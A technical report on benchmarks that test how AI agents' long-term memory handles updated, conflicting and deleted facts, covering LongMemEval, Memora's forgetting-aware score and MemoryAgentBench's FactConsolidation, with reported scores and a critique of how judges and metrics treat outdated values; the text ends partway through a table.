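# Benchmarks for updates, conflicts and deletions in the long-term memory of AI agents

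## How an agent's memory is stored, edited and tested

Training fixes a large language model's knowledge in its weights. Anything a user tells the model later is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it and includes it in the model's input again. A memory agent is a language-model system with software that keeps information from earlier interactions and uses it in later ones. It keeps this information outside the model's weights, in a memory store that may be a collection of text, a database or a graph.

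Stored facts go out of date. Suppose a shop's support agent remembers that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. On 1 June the shop cuts the window to 14 days, and the person who runs the agent (the operator) changes its memory to match. This is an operator edit, as distinct from a remark a customer makes in conversation. The operator wants to know whether the edit has taken effect, which can mean several things, and testing the agent's answers checks only one of them.

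### The path of a remembered fact

A fact goes through four steps before an agent uses it: writing, storing, retrieving and reading.

Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) tested a common type of memory system in *Beyond Downstream QA*. To write to memory, the system first uses a language model to extract short factual statements, such as "customers may return goods within 30 days", from each new document or message. It then computes an embedding for each statement, which is a list of numbers (1,024 in this system). Statements with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

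When the system stores a new statement, it looks up the existing fact with the closest embedding, and a language model labels the relation between the two. The new statement may create a new fact, or it may update, reinforce or conflict with the old one. If the model labels "14 days" as an update, a rewritten fact replaces the old one. If the model labels it as a reinforcement, the system keeps the old wording and raises its confidence in that fact by 0.1.

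Retrieving happens later, when a question comes in. A search picks out a few records that resemble the question, based in this system on a weighted mix of shared keywords and embedding similarity. In the last step, reading, a language model called the reader receives the question and the retrieved records, but not the rest of the store, and writes the answer.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) describes much the same path as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The paper points out that faults in this loop are hard to trace because a mistake in writing or managing stays hidden until the agent reads the memory. A wrong refund answer in July may result from a label that a model chose on 1 June.

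### Three designs

How much of this path an agent has depends on its design. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) sort memory agents into three groups in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, the paper that introduced the benchmark MemoryAgentBench.

Long-context agents keep the recent history in the model's context window, the text a model can take in at once. In the models Hu and colleagues describe, the window holds from 128,000 to over a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the window fills up, the oldest text drops out first. These agents have no separate record to edit. An operator can add a line giving the new 14-day limit, but then both figures are in the text, and the model has to use the later one every time it reads them.

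Retrieval agents keep past text outside the model and fetch the relevant parts, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Some match keywords, some compare embeddings, and some first build a structure such as a graph of people, things and relations. Edits are difficult because a plain similarity search ignores when a text was written. "Refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 14 days" are nearly the same sentence, so unless the old text is removed or marked as outdated, nothing in the search favours the new one.

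Agentic memory agents work in a loop in which the model can rephrase the question, search again, reflect on what it found and update its working memory. The effect of an operator's edit to such an agent depends on more decisions by the model, including those it makes after the edit.

The boundaries between the groups are loose, and a product can change groups from one release to the next. Hu and colleagues classify Mem0, a commercial memory system, under retrieval, while Mao and Zhao count it among the agents that decide whether to add, update, delete or keep a memory. According to *StaleBench* (2026), version 0.1.118 of Mem0 handled a changed fact with one addition and one update, which left only the current memory. In the 2.0.x releases, the instructions for taking in text permit only additions, and overwriting a record requires a separate function call with the record's identifier. An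 operator who only gives the agent a memo about the new policy therefore adds a second record and leaves the first unchanged.

### Update, conflict and deletion

The shop's change is an update, which replaces an older value of a fact with a new one. A conflict exists when two or more statements, stored or incoming, cannot all be true or cannot all apply now. Deletion removes a memory, after which the agent should neither state it nor act on it. For example, the shop might withdraw its refund promise, or a customer might ask the shop to remove her home address. An update can itself create a conflict if it adds "14 days" without removing "30 days".

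Conflicts also differ in what should happen to the older statement. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, distinguish three cases: a newer state has replaced an older one, a user has pointed out that a stored fact is wrong, or two statements that look contradictory are each true in their own context. They warn against resolving all three by always favouring the newest statement. In the refund window example, if the shop honours the old terms for anything bought before 1 June, a customer who bought a coat on 28 May still has 30 days to return it, and an agent that has deleted the old figure will start refusing her a refund too early.

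Some designs therefore keep superseded values. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) proposes recording a fact's new value and keeping the old one as historical evidence. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), Zep, a graph-based memory system, marks an outdated entry as invalid but leaves it in place. The drawback is that the old value is still in the store, so every later search has to take the mark into account.

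### Three meanings of "forgetting"

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for at least three different operations, which makes results look more transferable than they are. For example, *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) lists deletion, decay, merging and compression under that heading.

Sometimes the word means replacing an old value. MemoryAgentBench has a category called selective forgetting, which scores whether an agent prefers newer facts over the older ones they contradict. An agent can get full marks there with every old fact still in its store. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, treat replacement as a matter of degree. Each memory has a strength *v*, and when a contradicting memory arrives, the old one's strength drops to

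*v* × exp(−*ρ* × *a*)

where *ρ* sets how hard the system suppresses old values, and *a* is the time between the two memories divided by a fixed window, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The formula has an odd consequence for an operator. An edit to a policy older than the window suppresses it by the full factor exp(−*ρ*). An edit that fixes a typo from five minutes ago has an *a* close to zero, so the wrong entry keeps nearly all its strength.

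Forgetting can also mean removal on request, as when the customer wants her address removed so that nobody can get it out of the agent again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes hard deletion, which permanently removes a record, from expiration, which deactivates it on a schedule, and soft suppression, which keeps it but lowers its priority in retrieval. Only hard deletion attempts what the customer asked for, but it works on one record in one store and may leave residue, which is information that someone can still recover from the agent.

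The remaining job is pruning, which discards memories that seem unimportant to save space and keep searches fast. FadeMem does this separately from handling contradictions. Each memory's strength decays over time, more slowly if the agent uses it, and FadeMem deletes the weakest. Wei and colleagues report a 45% cut in storage. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) pruned 9.8% of the nodes from a graph memory, and judged accuracy fell only from 0.300 to 0.284. However, they chose the nodes by recency, frequency of access, number of links and age, so the result doesn't show that the pruned nodes included outdated values or facts someone had asked to remove. A refund window that an agent looks up forty times a day would score high on recency and frequency even if the shop had since changed its policy.

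### Five checks on one edit

After the operator has changed 30 days to 14, there are five things to check.

1. The stored record has changed. The store holds "14 days", and "30 days" is gone or carries a mark that it no longer applies.
2. The agent retrieves the right record when a refund comes up.
3. The answer is right: when someone asks about the refund window, the agent replies "14 days".
4. The action is right: when a customer wants to return something she bought 20 days ago, in June or later, the agent does not issue the refund.
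5. No derived copy keeps the old value. A derived copy is a summary, extracted fact or index entry that the software made from an original record.

A memory system can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, it may store a correct record that a search never returns. *EvalMem* (2026) inspected the stores of seven memory systems and sorted their wrong answers by cause. On a dataset of simulated users whose circumstances change, it found retrieval faults in 25.9% of all questions, storage faults in 9.7%, and reader faults in 5.0%. In *StaleBench*, Mem0 2.0.11 returned the current fact among its top five results in 82% of cases but had trouble ranking it first.

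An agent can also retrieve the right record but fail to base its answer on it, which *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) terms a utilisation failure. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of memories that later information has made invalid, the updated evidence was about a desert and ranked fourth in the search results, behind an old memory about window seals. The agent still proposed insulating the seals and keeping indoor moisture down.

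Operators probably have most reason to worry about the gap between an agent's answers and its actions. An agent asked about the refund window knows which fact to look up. When a customer writes that she bought a kettle 20 days ago and would like her money back, the agent has to recognise that a stored policy applies. In *DolphinBench*, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) make this argument against question-and-answer tests in general. Asking which messaging platform a team uses reveals that a fact about platforms exists, whereas an instruction to post an update in the team's channel does not. (All three work for Mem0, which has a product to sell, but the argument does not depend on that.) *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tests separately whether an agent recognises that an old state no longer holds and whether it produces a plan that fits the new one. Old values can also influence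 behaviour without determining it. In a case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asked for resources on Indian classical music theory, and the agent recommended suitable ones but still tied them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts.

An agent can get every answer and action right on the day of the test while a derived copy still contains the old figure. For example, in May the agent might have compiled a digest of shop policies, or saved a note that a regular customer likes to use her full 30 days. Editing the original record changes neither. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in user profiles, where a claim may stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it. They consider it an open question how reliably systems can remove such claims.

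A correct answer does not prove that the store is correct, because a strong reader can sometimes work out the reply from a store that is partly wrong. Toma and colleagues scored one system's store against the facts it should have held, and its answers against the expected answers. The two scores differed by about 16 points on average, and in roughly one case in five, one passed while the other failed. The store usually scored higher than the answers, so a question-and-answer test understated the quality of this system's memory. The comparison covered only one system and 30 test cases. The study's main store score counts how many of the expected claims are present but deducts nothing for outdated ones, so a store that held both "14 days" and "30 days" after an edit could get full marks.

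### The parts of a benchmark

A memory benchmark consists of a history, an edit, a probe and a method of scoring.

The history is the text an agent reads before the test. Most of it is deliberately irrelevant, which is why it is called a haystack. LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about simulated chats, places the evidence for each question within about 115,000 tokens of text. DolphinBench provides roughly 500,000 tokens of messages for each of three invented office workers. Processing this much text is slow and expensive, so MemoryAgentBench uses the same history for many questions. One of its datasets has 300 questions about five long dialogues.

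An edit changes or removes a stored fact. In both MemoryAgentBench and DolphinBench, an edit arrives as a later passage that contradicts an earlier one. An operator who changes a record through a function call may bypass the memory-writing step altogether, so scores on these benchmarks are indirect evidence of how a system handles such changes.

The probe is the question or task that comes afterwards. It must test a case where the old and new values lead to different results. For example, a 20-day-old purchase can distinguish a 30-day window from a 14-day one, but a 10-day-old purchase can't because it falls within both. Probing can also change the stored memory. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* proposes a design in which every retrieval raises the prominence of the records it touches, so a long run of test questions would alter the memory. *EvalMem* avoids this in its changing-user dataset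 by asking the questions through a read-only channel.

Benchmarks may score answers by exact match, by word overlap with a reference answer, or with an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers right or wrong. LLM judges can recognize correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but they can also accept wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit by Penfield Labs in which one judge configuration accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic.

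A test also needs a control version with the same history but without the edit, because a model might produce "14 days" from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, rather than from the store. If the agent gives the new figure in the control version too, its answer is no evidence that the edit worked. Rathi and colleagues used a similar check. They ran an agent on every task twice with the relevant messages and twice without, and kept only the tasks that it passed both times with them and failed both times without.

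A question-and-answer test makes only one of the five checks directly, whether the answer is right. A right answer makes it more likely that the record changed and that retrieval found it, but it is weak evidence about actions and weaker still about derived copies. The other four checks require access to the system. *EvalMem* requires the store itself, the text that reached the reader and the final answer. DolphinBench requires a log of the agent's tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other software. An operator who rents a memory agent as a closed service may be able to see only the answers.

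## Questions about facts that change during simulated conversations

In the benchmark LongMemEval, a simulated user mentions a fact in one chat, mentions a newer version of it in a later chat, and then asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how they made its 500 questions and the chat histories around them. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and developers of memory systems still report scores on the benchmark.

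### Building the questions and the histories

Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 attributes of a person, such as commuting, pets and job promotions. For each attribute, a language model wrote an invented user's background and proposed questions and answers about it. Human experts kept about 5% of the roughly 1,000 proposals for each type of question, after much rewriting. The experts then broke each answer into evidence statements, which are the separate facts an agent needs to reply.

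Each evidence statement got its own chat session, with one model playing the user and another the assistant. The user model had instructions to reveal the fact in passing while asking for help with something else. For example, someone who has just bought a car mentions it while asking about car insurance. Annotators read every session and edited about 70% of them. They checked that each session contained the intended evidence and no other, and that the wording sounded human. The dataset took about 400 hours of human work.

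Because the evidence is indirect, an agent can fail a question just by missing the remark. This risk does not arise when an operator edits a record directly.

The evidence sessions then go into a haystack of unrelated chats. Half of these are simulated chats about other attributes, and the rest come in equal parts from the public collections ShareGPT and UltraChat. The shorter version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens per question. According to *MoM* (2026), a paper on a memory system that uses the benchmark, it averages 47.7 sessions per question, of which 1.9 contain evidence. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens per question.

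Wu and colleagues chose filler that would not contradict the evidence, since a contradiction could make the reference answer wrong. That keeps the marking reliable, but it also makes the histories simpler than a real memory store. For a changed fact, the history contains an old value, a new value and a lot of text about other things. A shop's memory might also hold a 30-day window for gift cards and a 14-day window for sale items, which the agent would have to tell apart from the change in the general policy.

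### One question from evidence to mark

LongMemEval has a category called knowledge update for facts that change. In one example, a user planning a trip recalls snorkelling with their family in Hawaii last month. In a later chat, the user mentions a family trip to Paris last week. The question is where the user went on their most recent family trip, and the reference answer is Paris.

The agent receives the timestamped sessions one at a time, in date order, and then a question dated later than all of them. An LLM judge, GPT-4o in the original set-up, receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's reply and marking instructions for this category, and answers yes or no. The judge does not see the chats or the memory store.

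The family in this example did go to Hawaii, but it is no longer their latest trip, and nobody in the conversation points out the change. An agent can answer correctly by keeping both trips with their dates, so a good score in this category doesn't show that the agent removes or even marks old values.

An agent can also answer a question about a changed fact correctly without retrieving both the old and the new statement. In their error analysis, Wu and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only if the search returned all the evidence, which for a changed fact means both statements. About 90% of the correct answers followed a successful retrieval. Most of the others were answers to knowledge-update questions for which the search had found only the new value, so the answering model had no conflict to resolve. The user still gets the right answer, but a differently worded question might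 retrieve the old value instead.

If retrieval returns both the old and the new value, their dates can show which is current. Wu and colleagues sort retrieved items by timestamp before the reader model sees them. *MoM* describes a more explicit method. The software takes every pair of retrieved messages that have different dates and an embedding similarity of at least 0.55, and asks a model whether the two give different values for the same thing. If they do, the software drops the earlier message, so the model never has to judge which value is older.

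This happens again for each question and does not change the store. It also depends on correct dates. An operator who corrected a policy document and imported it under its original date could lose the correction, because a rule like this one might treat the corrected text as the older version.

LongMemEval's knowledge-update category is small, with 78 questions according to *MoM*, and not all of these test an update. The benchmark includes 30 questions with a false premise, which Wu and colleagues made by modifying questions of other types. An example is how many fish are in a 30-gallon tank that the user never mentioned, where the agent should say that it doesn't know. *MutMem* (2026), which describes a memory system with controls on who may change a record, counts the category's false-premise questions separately. This leaves 72 knowledge-update questions and six that test whether an agent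 declines to answer.

### The judge accepts the old value alongside the new one

For knowledge-update questions, the judge's instructions allow a reply to contain previous information "as long as the updated answer is the required answer". This is sensible because people often explain a change by mentioning what it replaced, and a judge that rejected every reply containing the old value would mark some of the best answers wrong.

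Suppose the question is how long customers have to return something, and the reference answer is 14 days. Here are three possible replies:

- "14 days."
- "It was 30 days, but since 1 June it's 14."
- "The refund window is 14 days. We take returns for up to 30 days, so the coat you bought three weeks ago is fine."

The first two are correct, and the second is probably the most helpful to a customer who remembers the old terms. The third is confused, and anyone who relied on it would send back a coat that the shop no longer has to accept. It still passes on a literal reading of the rule, because it contains the required answer along with some previous information. A particular judge model might reject it, but the instructions don't require that.

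All three replies earn the same mark, so the category score does not distinguish agents that treat the old value as history from agents that treat both values as current. This distinction matters to operators because an agent that treats both as current may well act on the old policy when a customer asks for a refund.

Wu and colleagues checked the judge against human experts. On knowledge-update questions, the judge and the experts agreed on all 60 sampled replies, 30 from each of two models. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rule as intended, but it does not show whether the rule suits an operator.

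Some developers also replace the official judge's instructions with their own. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026), which presents the open-source memory system Engram, reports that a generic prompt asking whether two answers gave the same information was stricter than the official judge. Wang returned to the official wording, including its tolerance of old information, because the scores were otherwise not comparable.

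LongMemEval has no category for deletion, but Wu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that the lack of a "deletion" operator could make memory systems less trustworthy. Other benchmarks directly test requests to forget.

### A hand test of ChatGPT and Coze in 2024

In the first two weeks of August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. Both offered memory only through their websites, so five annotators typed in the chats by hand, turn by turn, and asked each question in a new session. They graded the replies themselves and cleared the assistant's memory before the next question. The work took about 150 hours in all, so the researchers used only 97 questions and cut each history to between three and six sessions, about a tenth of the length of LongMemEval-S.

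The published fractions correspond to 24 knowledge-update questions. ChatGPT answered 20 of them correctly with GPT-4o and 16 with GPT-4o mini. Coze answered 9 correctly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5 with GPT-4o. With so few questions, small differences between these scores mean little, but the gap between the two products is large.

ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58% of the 97 questions correctly. The same model got 92% when it could read the whole chat history, so most of the loss came from the memory system rather than the model's reading ability.

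Coze often did not record facts that the user had mentioned only indirectly. ChatGPT generally recorded a fact right after the session in which it came up, but often altered it later while compressing the history. Wu and colleagues saw a related effect in their own experiments, where replacing the original chats with summaries or extracted facts lowered overall accuracy because details were lost.

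Both products have changed since 2024, so the scores are of historical interest only. The ChatGPT finding is still a useful warning about when to test, because a later round of compression could change a record that looked correct five minutes after an operator edited it. In LongMemEval, each question comes once, at the end of the history, so the score alone doesn't show whether the agent never stored the fact or stored it and later corrupted it.

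### Knowledge-update scores in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report scores on LongMemEval-S by category. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) compares two versions of the MemStrata memory system with two set-ups of Letta, a commercial system that grew out of the research project MemGPT. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports on Maximem Synap, a commercial product, and *Eywa* (2026) reports on a system that records where each memory came from. The table also includes results for MutMem and Engram. For comparison, it shows the multi-session category, in which the agent has to combine facts from several chats.

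| System | Reported by | Knowledge update | Multi-session | All 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximem Synap | *Agentic Context Management* | 100.0% | 75.2% | 92.0% |
| Eywa | *Eywa* | 96.2% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| MemStrata CL1 | Yadav | 94.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% |
| MemStrata 7k | Yadav | 93.6% | 69.2% | 84.0% |
| MutMem | *MutMem* | 93.1% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| Letta, 100,000-token limit | Yadav | 92.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
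| Engram | Wang | 87.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| Letta, 8,000-token limit | Yadav | 80.8% | 65.4% | 77.4% |

The scores in these rows cannot be ranked directly, because the papers use different readers and judges, and Engram and MutMem count the false-premise questions separately. Maximem's perfect score was reported by its vendor, and GPT-5 mini both wrote and graded the answers. *Agentic Context Management* warns against comparing scores from different set-ups, citing a competitor whose overall score varied between 81.6% and 85.2% when only the answering model changed. Wang notes that the same system can appear at 58%, 66% or 92% depending on the source.

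Even the baseline score varies between studies. Wang gave a reader the entire history without any memory system, and it scored 73.2% overall. Yadav did the same with a different reader and judge and got 92.8%. Wang also found a bug that had at one point cut the baseline's input down to the oldest sessions. This error is especially damaging in a test of updates, because the newest value is usually in the missing part.

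Yadav's comparison is the best documented of these. GPT-5.5 judged the answers from all four configurations, and the requests to the reader for MemStrata CL1 and for Letta with the higher limit differed only in the evidence. Yadav develops MemStrata and used the benchmark while doing so, as the paper acknowledges. On knowledge updates, the two MemStrata versions got 74 and 73 of the 78 questions right, and Letta got 72. On multi-session questions, the MemStrata versions got 117 and 92 of the 133 right, and Letta got 107.

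A lead of two questions is too small to rank systems. When Yadav repeated unchanged requests, between 1.5% and 2.3% of the marks changed, which would be one or two questions in a set of 78. The standard 95% interval for a score of 74 out of 78 is also wide, with a true rate between about 88% and 98%. The subset can still identify a weak configuration, such as Letta at the lower limit, which got only 63, but it no longer separates the strong ones.

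Longer histories may not help much in testing how agents handle changed facts. MemStrata CL1 fell from 463 to 427 correct answers out of 500 on LongMemEval-M, but Yadav reports that the losses were mostly in multi-session questions and questions about time.

A system can score high without updating anything. MemStrata has a mechanism for replacing outdated facts, but the version in this test did not use it. It searched the original chats and passed dated excerpts to the reader, which had to work out which value was current. Yadav says the scores do not show that stale-fact errors are gone. With the full history and no memory system, the same reader scored 464 out of 500 overall, one more than MemStrata.

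Engram, by contrast, marks an old fact as invalid from the date of a new one if the two have the same subject and relation but different values and clearly contradict each other. It never deletes the old fact. However, the reader also receives two excerpts from the original chats and up to 28 session summaries. Wang added the raw text because the facts alone had lost too much detail, but it can expose the reader to an outdated value that the system has already marked invalid. Engram's 87.5% is lower than MemStrata's 94.9%, but the two systems were tested with different readers and judges, so the gap is not evidence against marking old facts.

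Scores on LongMemEval's update questions may be close to their ceiling because each history contains so few updates. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark that questions agents repeatedly as the history grows, leaves plenty of room for improvement. It separately scores questions about a fact's current value, its earlier values and how it changed over time. At the first two checkpoints, Gemini 3 Flash, reading the history directly, correctly answered 66.0% of questions about current values and 59.6% about earlier values. At the seventh and eighth checkpoints, the figures were 39.7% and 47.1%.

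The same reversal occurred with two other language models and with HippoRAG 2, a graph-based retrieval system. All four started out better at answering questions about current values and ended up better at answering questions about old ones. Some wrong answers about current values were presumably not the outdated value, but the trend suggests that these systems may not reliably use the latest edit.

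### Long chains of updates and deletions

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark built around frequent change. By their count, a LongMemEval question involves changes in at most two sessions. In Memora, a question about a simulated week follows an average of 2.7 updates or deletions. For a simulated quarter, the average is 14.8 and the maximum is 94.

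The benchmark has ten invented professionals, such as a software engineer and a designer. A simulator plans what happens in each of their sessions: a new preference, an expense, a change to a draft document, a goal that the user drops, or small talk. It records the complete state of the user's information before and after each session, so the correct answer to any question follows from the record. Language models then turn the plan into conversations. Three models check each conversation against the plan, and it goes into the benchmark only if all three approve. People also check a 5% sample.

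A quarter averages 1,991 sessions per person, with 1,171 changes to the user's information. About 63% of these changes add information, 18% update it and 19% delete it.

The questions fall into three groups. Remembering questions require the agent to reproduce stored information, for example in a project summary. Reasoning questions require it to combine stored items, for example to work out how much of a grocery budget is left. Recommending questions require suggestions that fit the user's current tastes.

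#### How the score treats outdated memories

Each question comes with a checklist. Some items name valid information that the reply must include, and others name outdated or deleted information that it must leave out. Three judge models vote on each item, and their decisions matched those of human annotators 88.3% of the time. The score, which Uddin and colleagues call Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), is

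FAMA = max(0, *P* − *λ* × (1 − *A*))

where *P* is the share of required items that the reply includes, *A* is the share of forbidden items that it leaves out, and *λ* is the number of forbidden items divided by the total number of items on the checklist.

The refund question has one required item (14 days) and one forbidden item (30 days), so *λ* is ½. The reply "14 days" scores 1. The muddled reply about the coat includes both items, so it scores 1 − ½ = ½, but it would get full marks under LongMemEval's rule. "30 days" on its own scores 0.

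The sensible reply, "It was 30 days, but since 1 June it's 14", also drops to ½ if the checklist forbids any mention of 30 days. Such a rule can err in the opposite direction from LongMemEval's, by marking an agent down for explaining a change correctly.

The formula also makes the penalty smaller on long checklists, because *λ* × (1 − *A*) equals the number of forbidden items in the reply divided by the total number of items. A weekly question has about 5 items on average and a quarterly one about 16, so a single outdated statement lowers the score by 0.2 on a weekly question and only 0.06 on a quarterly one. An agent that gets 15 things right and quotes the old refund window would still score about 0.94, though the mistake might matter more than that to a shop that pays refunds under the wrong policy.

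#### Results

Uddin and colleagues tested six memory agents, all with GPT-4o mini as the reader. The table gives their FAMA scores out of 100 for the weekly and quarterly histories.

| Agent | Remembering, week / quarter | Recommending, week / quarter | Reasoning, week / quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 / 40.8 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 2.0 / 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 / 39.1 | 48.9 / 33.9 | 30.0 / 11.0 |
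| Mem0 | 40.4 / 19.9 | 52.6 / 38.5 | 16.0 / 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 / 15.2 | 68.9 / 45.6 | 18.0 / 1.0 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 / 25.1 | 62.6 / 44.0 | 20.7 / 5.5 |
| Nemori | 65.1 / 33.8 | 52.8 / 41.7 | 18.7 / 6.5 |

They also gave four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as much of the history as would fit in the context window. The models scored between 17 and 28 on remembering, well below the best agents. On recommending, they beat most of the agents over a quarter, with scores between 44 and 53. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which a plausible suggestion can earn credit even if the model missed some of the user's preferences.

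Low scores here can result from incomplete retrieval as well as from using outdated information. Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers by hand, 25 from the best-performing agent on each of three tasks. In recommending, 16 of the 25 errors came from an old preference that the agent should have dropped. For example, an agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Incomplete retrieval, where the agent finds only some of the required items, caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning.

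The penalty measures outdated information more directly than the total score does. Across the three tasks, which together are scored out of 300, the memory agents lost an average of 18.2 points to it over a week and 29.5 over a quarter. It grew even though each outdated item takes off fewer points on the longer checklists, so the agents were probably repeating many more of them. For the language models without extra reasoning, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because the longer histories no longer fitted into the context window, rather than because the models had become better at ignoring old facts. They often had neither the old value nor the new one.

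The penalty also changes which agent scores best. On the monthly histories, MemoryOS and A-Mem included more of the required information than Nemori, but they also repeated more outdated information. After the deduction, Nemori scored higher than both. An operator who chose among the three on recall alone would have picked one more likely to quote an old policy.

FAMA combines outdated and deleted items in one score, so an agent that handles updates well and deletions badly could score the same as one with the opposite problem. Someone who has to honour deletion requests would need separate scores for updates and deletions.

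Uddin and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the difficulty, because real users are vaguer and more contradictory than simulated ones. That may be true of the wording, but the simulated facts change more often than they would in some real uses. The simulation has nearly 2,000 sessions in a quarter, or about 22 a day, and the user's information changes about 13 times a day. An agent for a shop that revises its refund policy twice a year has far fewer changes to track.

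## Streams of numbered facts that contradict each other

LongMemEval and Memora embed each change in a conversation, where an agent can miss it. FactConsolidation, a dataset in MemoryAgentBench, instead gives the agent a numbered list of short factual sentences. Many of them contradict an earlier one, and the agent has to answer from the latest version. FactConsolidation supplies only 200 of MemoryAgentBench's 2,071 questions, but it determines a quarter of the overall score because the score weights four categories equally and FactConsolidation is the only dataset in one of them, selective forgetting.

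### How Hu and colleagues built the list

The facts come from MQuAKE, a 2023 dataset for testing methods that edit a model's weights. Each edit in MQuAKE pairs a true statement with a rewritten version that contradicts it. Hu and colleagues combined many of these pairs into lists of numbered sentences, always giving the true version the smaller number. The lists are about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens long, and the main results use the longest.

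The agent receives the list in chunks, usually of 512 tokens. Each chunk comes in a message from a user who asks the agent to memorise the facts and says that the questions will depend on the order of the facts. After the last chunk, the agent gets 100 questions about the list. Either all of them need one fact each (single-hop) or all need several facts combined (multi-hop).

With each question, Hu and colleagues instruct the agent to treat facts with larger serial numbers as newer and to use the newest fact when facts conflict. They also instruct it to answer only from the list, regardless of what is true in the real world. The answer can be at most ten tokens long and counts as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word.

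Changes are packed much more tightly here than in the simulated chats. In *Memory of Memory*, the paper on the MoM system described in the previous section, Qin and Lu (2026) count 239 keys in the 6,000-token list, which is roughly one key for every 25 tokens. A key is a subject together with one of its attributes, such as the author of a particular book.

### A question about one fact and a question about two

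Here are four lines in the style of the dataset, invented for illustration:

- 212. The author of *Dracula* is Bram Stoker.
- 340. Bram Stoker died in London.
- 518. Oscar Wilde died in Paris.
- 907. The author of *Dracula* is Oscar Wilde.

A single-hop question would be "Who is the author of *Dracula*?" Line 212 names Bram Stoker and line 907 names Oscar Wilde, so the correct answer is Oscar Wilde, because 907 is the larger number. If a search returns only line 212, the agent will answer Bram Stoker, since it has no sign that a newer line exists. If the search returns both, the agent can use the serial numbers to choose between them, provided they are still attached. A system that stores the raw text keeps the numbers, but one that uses a model to rewrite each chunk as short facts may drop them. Without the numbers, the agent can't apply the rule in the prompt, so the system needs to have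 resolved the conflict when it stored the facts.

An example of a multi-hop question is "In which city did the author of *Dracula* die?" The agent needs line 907 and then line 518, which gives Paris. If it starts from line 212, it gets London, also from two sentences in the list. Retrieval is harder too, because the question doesn't mention Wilde. A search on the question's wording is unlikely to return line 518, so the agent may need to search again after finding line 907.

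Operators create questions like this whenever they change a fact that other facts depend on. If a shop switches to a new courier, a customer who asks where to drop off a return needs the new courier's address, which the operator's edit may not mention.

### Scores for models from 2024 and 2025

Versions of the paper differ in which systems they list. The scores below are percentages on the 262,000-token list, from the version that Hu and colleagues revised after ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report from the published scores.

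| System | What it works from | Single-hop | 95% interval | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | The whole list | 78 | 69–85 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | The last 128,000 tokens | 60 | 50–69 | 5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Passages found through a graph | 54 | 44–63 | 5 |
| BM25 | Passages found by keyword | 48 | 38–58 | 3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 18 | 12–27 | 2 |
| Zep | A graph of dated facts | 7 | 3–14 | 3 |

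BM25 is a standard keyword search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. All four retrieval systems use GPT-4o-mini as their reader. With no memory system and only the last 128,000 tokens in its window, GPT-4o-mini scored 45 on single-hop and 5 on multi-hop questions.

With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The single-hop scores of GPT-4o, HippoRAG-v2 and BM25 are therefore too close to rank. The single-hop results show that GPT-5-mini was better than all three, and that the reader model used with Mem0 and Zep scored lower with either system than without it. On multi-hop questions, where scores of 5 and 2 differ by three questions, only GPT-5-mini has a score clearly different from the others.

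Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow for predicting scores on another list, because all the questions in a set are about the same list. Mem0 scored 22 on the 32,000-token list, 8 on the 64,000-token list and 18 on the longest, but the middle length is probably not the hardest for it.

Mem0 and Zep were also at a disadvantage because Hu and colleagues fed them chunks of 4,096 tokens instead of 512 to save time and money. If the long list is as dense as the short one, each chunk contains at least 150 facts, and a model has to extract all of them from a single message. An operator who changes a refund window edits only one fact, so Mem0's 18% is poor evidence of how often such an edit would succeed. The results are also old, and some later pipelines have scored considerably higher.

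### Failures in reading and reasoning

Because these scores were so low, Hu and colleagues tested o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, to check whether the task was solvable. On the 6,000-token list, it answered 100% of single-hop questions and 80% of multi-hop questions correctly. On the 32,000-token list, those scores fell to 61% and 14%.

They concluded that the task is valid and that current agents are weak at reasoning over long histories. The perfect single-hop score shows that the questions can be answered and that the rule is clear. But o4-mini had the list in its context window, so the check did not test a memory store. It shows that a model can lose track of which fact is newest even when every fact is in its context.

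Other models also got worse as the list grew, though not all of them did. These are single-hop scores:

| Model | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
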